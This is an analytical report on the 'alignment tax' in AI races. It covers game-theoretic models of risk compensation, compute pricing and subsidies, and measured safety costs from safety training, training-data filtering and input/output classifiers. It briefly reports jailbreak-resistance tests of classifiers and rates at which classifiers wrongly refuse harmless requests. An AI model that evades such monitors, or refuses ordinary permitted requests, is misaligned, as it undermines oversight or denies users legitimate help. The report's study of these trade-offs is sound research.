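In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.7, enmity is 0.5, both face a tax of 1, and the leader's safety is 0.6. If only the laggard's tax falls to 0.5, the laggard can undercut the leader while keeping more of its precautions, so undercutting becomes more attractive. The leader then has to lower its safety to 0.4, and the disaster risk rises from 40 to 60 per cent. If only the leader's tax falls to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

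A leader could therefore make this race more dangerous by giving a laggard the safety methods that the leader already uses. The effect disappears at maximum enmity, because the laggard then takes no precautions, so its tax doesn't matter.

### A race worth joining

A lower alignment tax can also bring in a team that would otherwise stay out. We return to the race in which either of two equal teams can withdraw, using the additive tax, the difference form, m = 10 and e = 0.5.

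| τ | Safety if both race | Value of racing | Value of withdrawing | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0, if one withdraws |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

At τ = 0.8, as before, one team is better off withdrawing. At τ = 0.55, racing is safe enough to be worthwhile but still ends in disaster 27 per cent of the time. The risk doesn't return to zero until the tax falls to 0.4.

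### Risk compensation

Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Many later studies found little or no effect of this kind. But the essay *Notes on risk compensation* points out that drivers would surely be more careful if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at them.

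The essay shows that compensation can outweigh a safety improvement even when there is only one laboratory and no race. The laboratory chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let c be that capability, w the amount of safety work that others have done, and v the value of life without the system, with a catastrophe worth 0. The laboratory's expected payoff is

exp(−c/w) × (c + v)

where exp(−c/w) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The best choice is c = w − v, or zero if that is negative. With v = 1, this gives:

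| Safety work w | Capability deployed c | Probability of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |

When little safety work has been done, the laboratory deploys nothing dangerous. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, so the laboratory accepts risks it previously avoided. If v = 0, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is 37 per cent however much safety work others do. Safety work raises this probability only if the laboratory considers life without the system worse than a catastrophe.

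These results assume that greater capability is always worth more. If c can't exceed 3, we calculate that raising w from 4 to 8 increases the probability of no catastrophe from 47 to 69 per cent. The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further safety work made each flight much safer.

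A commenter doubts that this applies to AI, since developers already going as fast as they can have no restraint to give up. The essay's author agrees that safety concerns were not holding developers back much at the time, but expects this to change as systems become more dangerous.

### Which advances make a race more dangerous?

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe (2022) study risk compensation between competitors. Their safety-performance tradeoff model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve outwards. A company can then keep the same performance and be safer, or accept more risk than it has to and perform better.

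Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of the SPT model. In the model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies respond by pursuing more performance. They stop when they reach a boundary beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety advances therefore lower risk most reliably when companies care so little about safety that they are already at that boundary.

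A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It can happen only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the contest has a particular functional form. The announcement doesn't specify the form, but our own calculations suggest that the difference form qualifies but not the ratio form.

Under a proportional tax with τ = 1, a team's score is x(1 − s). The probability that a winning system causes a disaster is 1 − s, which equals the score divided by x. Doubling x halves this probability at every score, so it is equivalent to a safety advance that works at every level of performance. The table gives the disaster risk for two equal teams with e = 1 and m = 5.

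| x | Risk if scores stay at 0.6 | Difference form | Ratio form | Difference form, scores limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

In the ratio form, if both teams double their scores, the ratio stays the same, so they end up with twice the performance and the same risk as before. In the difference form, the same doubling means that a given cut in safety gains a team twice as many points. Each point is still worth as much as before, so cutting safety becomes more rewarding and the risk rises. If scores are limited, the risk rises only until the teams reach the limit.

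A lower τ instead doubles or triples the safety a team gets for the capability it gives up, so it helps careful teams most and does nothing for a team that takes no precautions. This fits another Modeling Cooperation finding, that safety advances reduce the risk when they don't scale with performance. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly advises researchers, other things being equal, to try to improve the safety of the systems that laboratories were going to deploy anyway, not of the more powerful ones that fear of an accident is holding back.

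### A safer weapon that states are willing to use

Stafford and colleagues find the same problem in their model of two states. In one example, they set enmity at 0.3, put one state a knowledge level ahead, and give partial implementation, the safer option, a 5 per cent risk of disaster. They then vary the risk of full implementation, where a state deploys its most advanced version. We solved the example to calculate the total risk over the whole race.

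| Risk of full implementation | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Full | Full | Full | Up to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9–10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 4% |

Within each row, a safer technology lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. The jumps occur between rows, where a small change in the technology makes states switch strategies. Just above 17 per cent, the laggard considers its most advanced version too dangerous to use, but just below that level it deploys this version, and the leader responds by deploying its own.

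The reason for the leader's change at about 20 per cent is less obvious, because the version it stops using is no more dangerous than before. Waiting gives the laggard time to catch up, so the leader waits only if it expects both states to be careful once they are level.

If researchers cut the risk of full implementation from 25 to 15 per cent, we calculate that the total risk rises from 4 to 16 per cent at an enmity of 0.3. At an enmity of 0.6, it falls from 27 to 16 per cent, because the states were already deploying their most advanced versions. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, although enmity also makes the race more dangerous.

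These figures are again for the safest equilibrium, and they depend on states having only a few versions to choose from. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead. They don't conclude that safety research is harmful.

### When competitors give back only part of the gain

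In Gan's model of three laboratories, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept racing at the same speed. But they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

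Requiring more safety research also leads to faster racing. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory must devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, each puts all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe still falls to 54 per cent. Gan's laboratories can't choose their own share, so the model may miss ways they would offset the gain, such as cutting their own safety research when others do more.

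Faster safety progress can even encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safe limit on capability rises at speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. A higher g favours racing by making it less dangerous, but it favours restraint more, because careful firms can advance faster and so give up less growth by holding back.

In the earlier example with α = 2, β = 1 and a constant disaster rate of 0.4 above the limit, level firms couldn't sustain a safe pace at g = 0.5. We calculate from the paper's theorem that a safe pace and a permanent race are both equilibria at g = 0.7, and that a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium at g = 0.9. If the disaster rate instead starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the limit, a permanent race can remain an equilibrium even when g is close to 1.

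In Stafford and colleagues' example, safety research makes the reckless option safer but doesn't change the careful options. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it also makes the careful option more profitable, which accounts for the contrast between the two.

### Does more computing power help?

Computing power, or compute, can pay for both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues assume that developers buy compute and divide it between the two:

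performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 per cent chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive a developer's compute is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow as compute increases. The exponent θ (theta) determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

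Jensen and colleagues describe a high θ as a large safety tax, but their model contains two separate tradeoffs between safety and performance. Even at θ = 0, safety work reduces performance because a developer can't use the same chips for both. This is what the earlier sections call the alignment tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system also needs more safety work to be equally safe.

Now suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance. With α = β = 0.5, performance doubles. The extra safety compute alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but higher performance divides them by 2^θ. If the odds start at 4 to 1, they rise to about 5.7 to 1 at θ = 0.5, stay at 4 to 1 at θ = 1, and fall to about 2.8 to 1 at θ = 1.5.

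In general, multiplying all compute by a factor k multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by k^(α − θβ). This explains the main result of Jensen and colleagues, that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They tested this result numerically over many parameter values but did not prove it.

The exponent θ also determines the form of the alignment tax. Suppose a developer spends 20 per cent of its compute on safety and wants to double its performance without becoming less safe. The middle columns of the table show our calculations for α = β = 0.5.

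| θ | Safety compute needed | Safety's new share of compute | Effect of dearer compute on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 6% | Lowers it |
| 0.5 | Twice as much | 11% | Lowers it |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 20% | None |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 33% | Raises it |

A given level of safety takes a fixed amount of compute at θ = 0, as under an additive tax, and a fixed share of compute at θ = 1, as under a proportional tax. Similarly, doubling both teams' capabilities in the ratio-form races made the races safer under the additive tax and had no effect under the proportional one. Above θ = 1, safety takes a growing share of compute, which neither tax can represent, and making compute more expensive reduces the risk.

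A government that taxes or restricts compute to make AI safer therefore assumes that θ exceeds α/β. If θ doesn't exceed α/β, the same policy makes developers less safe. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, whether extra resources raise or lower the risk depends on the number of firms.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can spend freely on safety. This result holds only if the subsidised developer values performance just as a way to win. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because it increases performance without ending the competition.

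If one developer must receive a modest subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and halve the price of compute for one of them. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is safer because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. But at the highest values of θ they plot, giving no subsidy is safer still.

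When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is better. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap would push the weaker developer to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1. (At a negative θ, better performance makes a system easier to keep safe.)

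Subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire too. A reckless rival may take more risks to catch up, while a cautious developer that falls behind would react less strongly. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is reliably better only when its rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is. When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one.

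In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Jensen expects conditional subsidies to work much better, such as a compute discount for developers that pass a safety audit. A developer that cut its precautions to gain performance would lose the discount, and with it some of that gain.

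## What form do measured alignment taxes take?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured several alignment taxes, but none of those described below was designed to test what form the tax takes. Such a test would apply the same safety measure to models of different capability, check that each became safer by the same amount, and record how much capability each lost on a stated scale. Equal losses would suggest that the tax is additive on that scale, and equal percentage losses would suggest that it is proportional.

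### From language skills to reasoning

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax, the idea that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a training method that avoided it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues then made the first comprehensive study. They found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models reduced the loss most, but a small loss remained.

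More recent studies often measure reasoning instead. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the same safety training to three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All three have 32 billion parameters and come from the same base model. The training used two sets of 1,000 examples: DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

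Before safety training, the model s1.1-32B averaged 63.4 per cent on three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of harmful prompts. Safety training with SafeChain reduced these figures to 56.3 and 30.8 per cent. Training with DirectRefusal instead reduced harmful answers to 0.8 per cent, but reasoning accuracy fell to 32.5 per cent, below the 40.8 per cent that the base model scored before reasoning training.

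The table compares the three models on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, before and after DirectRefusal. We calculated the last column.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after | Points lost | Fall in harmful answers | Points lost per 10-point fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 23.2 | 59.6 points | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 15.2 | 44.4 points | 3.4 |
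| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 14.6 | 28.3 points | 5.2 |

The strongest model lost the most points, as it would under a proportional tax, but it also had more harmful behaviour to remove than the others. In the race models, τ is the loss per unit of safety, and the weakest model lost the most by that measure.

Training on SafeChain changes the order again. DeepSeek32B lost 1.0 point, the third model lost 7.1, and LIMO32B lost 8.1 and became slightly more harmful. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, so its style was familiar. The tax may depend more on how well the training data suits a model than on how capable the model is, but three models within 9 points of each other aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

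### One result on several scales

Even a clean experiment would not settle which scale to use. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B did worse on both AIME24, a mathematics competition that was hard for it, and MATH500, a set of problems that was easy for it. We can use the two tests as stand-ins for a weak model and a strong one.

| Measure of the loss | AIME24 (40.0% to 30.0%) | MATH500 (91.6% to 87.4%) |
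|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 25% | 5% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 17% | 50% |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In percentage points, the tax is more than twice as large on AIME24, where the model is weak, as on MATH500, where it is strong. Measured by the proportional increase in wrong answers, it is three times as large on MATH500. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, it is almost exactly the same on both. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.43 on AIME24 and from 10.9 to 6.9 on MATH500, a loss of about 36 per cent each time. So the same answers are consistent with a tax that shrinks with capability, grows with it, or stays fixed.

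The close match in log-odds is partly luck. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent means three fewer correct answers. The same training lowered the log-odds on GPQA by only 0.29.

Another measure is equivalent compute, which is how much less computing power an untaxed model would need to reach the same score. Huang and colleagues' results can't be converted to this measure without knowing how the scores rise with compute. For illustration, suppose that ten times as much compute doubles the odds of a correct answer on AIME24 and quadruples them on MATH500. The nearly identical losses in log-odds would then equal a loss of 77 per cent of the compute on AIME24 and 53 per cent on MATH500.

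Equivalent compute is the most useful of these scales for a race model, because developers buy compute and can compare how much they have with how much a rival has. Log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing models near the top of a benchmark, where scores can differ by only a few points.

### Does the loss grow with the size of the model?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured equivalent compute directly. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep out medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered the training data in two ways, by removing whole documents about medicine and by removing individual tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

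Both methods worked better on larger models. At the largest size, removing documents made training on medicine about 30 times less efficient, and removing tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. We calculate that the 1.8-billion-parameter model with tokens removed predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary 20-million-parameter model, assuming the usual rule that the best model size grows with the square root of compute.

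Most of this difference doesn't show up on multiple-choice tests. Models trained with either method scored near chance on two medical exams, and a score can't fall much below chance. A researcher with only the exam results might conclude that the two methods have about the same alignment tax.

The loss in medicine grows faster than a proportional tax. An ordinary model's error falls as a power of compute, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduces the exponent. If filtering halved the exponent, 100 times as much compute would improve the filtered model's performance in medicine only as much as 10 times as much would improve an ordinary model's. The share of compute that the developer effectively loses therefore rises as compute grows, which resembles a high θ in Jensen and colleagues' model.

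The filtering was meant to remove medical ability, so that loss counts as an alignment tax only if medical ability affects who wins the race. Outside medicine, removing tokens slightly lowered the largest model's scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. For a developer competing on general ability, the tax at that model size was close to zero.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measure the tax on general ability. Their method steers biology knowledge into a small part of a model during training and then deletes that part. In a model with 254 million parameters, it slowed training on everything else by 6 per cent. At that rate, it would add about 6 days to a 100-day training run and about 12 to a 200-day run, which is a proportional tax. They report the figure for only one model size, so the percentage might rise or fall in larger models.

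### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, tried something similar at a much larger scale. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the model's weights so that anyone could run it. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material.

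Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the material at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The test covered recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and the models had three attempts at each task.

Here too, the apparent size of the loss depends on the scale. A drop of 9.5 percentage points doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and cut the odds of success by 55 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. We calculate that the removal undid 17 per cent of the improvement since then in percentage points, or 27 per cent in log-odds.

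The effect on general benchmarks is harder to determine, because neither account gives general scores for the version trained without the removal. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the released model did much better than Kimi K3, scoring 55 rather than 44 on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to a much larger amount of additional training, and those gains could easily hide a small tax.

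The removal also had only a limited safety benefit. Maier points out that 81 per cent is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. On a different hacking test, run by Artificial Analysis, the released model scored 95 per cent, up from 58 per cent for Kimi K3.

### Classifiers, refusals and testing

Some safety measures add a second system to monitor the model instead of changing the model itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage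 points.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both the extra compute and the share of requests flagged. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used about 50 per cent more compute than the earlier system. They then added a first check that needs little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made, and sent only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. This cut the system's compute by a factor of more than 40. If the old overhead of 23.7 per cent applies to their comparison, we estimate that the new overhead is about 1 per cent. The new system flagged only one real request in 2,000 and was also the hardest to break.

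A classifier's overhead may be closer to an additive tax than a proportional one, although it looks proportional. A classifier that uses 1 unit of compute per word adds 25 per cent to the compute used by a model that needs 4 units per word, but only 5 per cent if the model needs 20. The percentage stays constant only if developers enlarge the classifier in proportion to the model, which they might have to do if stronger models can help people evade a weak classifier.

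Extra compute also doesn't necessarily set a developer back in the race. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some Anthropic models, which cuts into the company's margins. Lower margins matter in a race if the company would have spent the money on research or lower prices. Amodei worries that companies could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each removes its classifiers to save money.

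Refusals are more like a win-probability tax, because a customer whose harmless request is refused may go to a competitor even if the model would have answered well. The tax may differ between customers, though. Chemical-weapons classifiers seem more likely to block harmless questions from a research chemist than from a novelist, so a developer that sells mainly to chemists could face a higher tax than the average suggests.

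Testing before release also takes time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that outside testers spent about 4,700 hours attacking an early version of their classifiers. Divided equally among the 405 people Anthropic invited, that is less than 12 hours each, so total hours of work are a poor measure of how long testing delays a release. *Z.ai*, another Chinese developer, did postpone publishing a model's weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a developer can often sell access to a model before it publishes the weights.

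The table sorts these costs by the form they most resemble.

| Cost | Closest form | What could change the form |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or a delayed release | Additive, measured in days | Stronger models may need longer tests |
| Slower training | Proportional | The percentage may depend on model size |
| Running classifiers | Additive or proportional | Whether classifiers grow with the model |
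| Wrongly refused requests | Win-probability, with the sale going to a rival | Advanced users may meet more refusals |
| Lower benchmark scores | Depends on the scale | Percentage points, log-odds or compute |

A fixed delay can also become a proportional tax if we measure it in progress instead of days. If one developer advances by 2 units of capability a week and another by 1, the faster developer loses 4 units to a two-week delay and the slower one loses 2.

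### When safety work helps

An alignment tax can be negative. Jiang and colleagues, who created the SafeChain dataset, reported that training on it made models safer and improved their reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues dispute this because reasoning got worse in all their comparisons. But they used only 1,000 of the SafeChain examples, so the two groups' results may differ because of the training as well as the models.

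Rathi and Radford found a clearer benefit, where removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. After this refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. Removing whole documents had the opposite effect, and left the model refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

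Some definitions make a negative tax impossible to record. *SAVeR²*, for example, counts the tax as zero if reasoning performance improves. If safety training lowers one model's score by 4 points and raises another's by 4, the average tax under this definition is 2 points, although the average change is zero. This difference matters in a race because a developer with a zero or negative tax has no competitive reason to cut its precautions.

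### From a lower score to a lower chance of winning

The same measured loss may change who leads on one test but not on another. By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and by 25.2 points on a scientific version of it. A safety measure that lowered Opus's score by 1 point on each would put it behind Kimi on the first test but leave it 24.2 points ahead on the second.

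Which model scores higher also depends on the test. In the independent results that Franzen reports, Kimi leads 73 to 70 per cent on automating business software, and Opus leads 61 to 52 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Kimi also costs half as much to use, so some customers would choose it even if it scored lower.

The same measured tax can also have a small or large effect depending on how decisive the race is. Suppose two developers are level, and one accepts the 6 per cent slowdown that Shilov and colleagues measured. In a ratio-form contest over compute, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 49.3 per cent if decisiveness is 0.5, and to 24 per cent if decisiveness is 20.

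Such a difference can arise with Elo ratings, which convert a gap in points into a chance of winning a single comparison, in the same way as a difference-form contest. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Opus is rated 1,866 and Kimi 1,846. This 20-point gap means that Opus should win about 53 per cent of comparisons.

Suppose a customer tries both models on many tasks and buys the one that wins more often. If the tasks are independent and there are no ties, we calculate that Opus wins the sale 72 per cent of the time after 101 tasks and 97 per cent of the time after 1,001. A safety measure that lowered Opus's score by those 20 points would therefore barely reduce its sales to customers who tried one task, but would reduce its sales to customers who tried 1,001 by almost half.
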